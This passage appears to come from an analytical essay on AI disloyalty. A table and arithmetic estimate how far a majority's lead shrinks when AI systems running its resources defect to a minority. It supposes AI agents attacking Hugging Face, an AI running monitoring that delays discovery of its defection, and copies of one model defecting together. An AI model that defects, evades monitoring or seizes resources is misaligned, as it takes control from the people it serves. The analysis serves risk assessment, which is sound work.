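
| Share of the majority's resources that defects | Majority | Minority | Ratio |
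|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 1% | 98.0 | 2.0 | 49 to 1 |
| 10% | 89.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 to 1 |
| 25% | 74.3 | 25.8 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.98 to 1 |

If an attack had destroyed 10% of the majority's resources, the majority would still lead by 89 to 1. Defection of the same share does far more damage because it makes the minority almost 11 times as rich. If the loyal majority then commits only a tenth of what it has left, while the minority and the defectors commit everything, they outspend it by 10.9 to 8.9.

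An AI that runs a power station might lose control of it once the staff notice what is happening, because they might cut its connection or take back the controls by hand. The table therefore probably overstates what a defector could keep. But noticing takes time. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and an AI that runs the majority's monitoring could delay discovery further.

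The average chance of defection is a poor measure of the danger, because copies of one model may all defect together. Suppose that a single model runs half of the majority's resources and has a 5% chance of being disloyal. The average loss is 2.5% of the majority's resources, but in practice either none of them defect or half do, which suddenly makes the two sides almost equal.

The majority could divide the same work among ten different models, each running 5% of its resources. If each has an independent 5% chance of being disloyal, all ten will almost never defect together, but the chance that at least one defects rises to 40%. One defection would leave the majority with a lead of about 16 to 1, so using different models is a sensible precaution for a long war but a bad one if a single disloyal model could release a pathogen. The models' chances of disloyalty may also not be independent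 if their developers used similar methods or built them with the help of the same earlier AI.

The majority can also keep AI away from its most important resources, but then it may commit less to the contest. Suppose the majority can put 10 units of its own into defence against a minority with 1 unit, and can add 20 more by letting an AI run them. If the AI is loyal, the majority leads by 30 to 1. If the AI defects to the minority, the majority has 10 units against 21. In the ratio form with *m* at 1, an attack succeeds about 9% of the time without the AI's help, 3% with a loyal AI and 68% with a disloyal one. Handing over the 20 units makes the majority safer only if the chance that the AI is disloyal is below about 9%.
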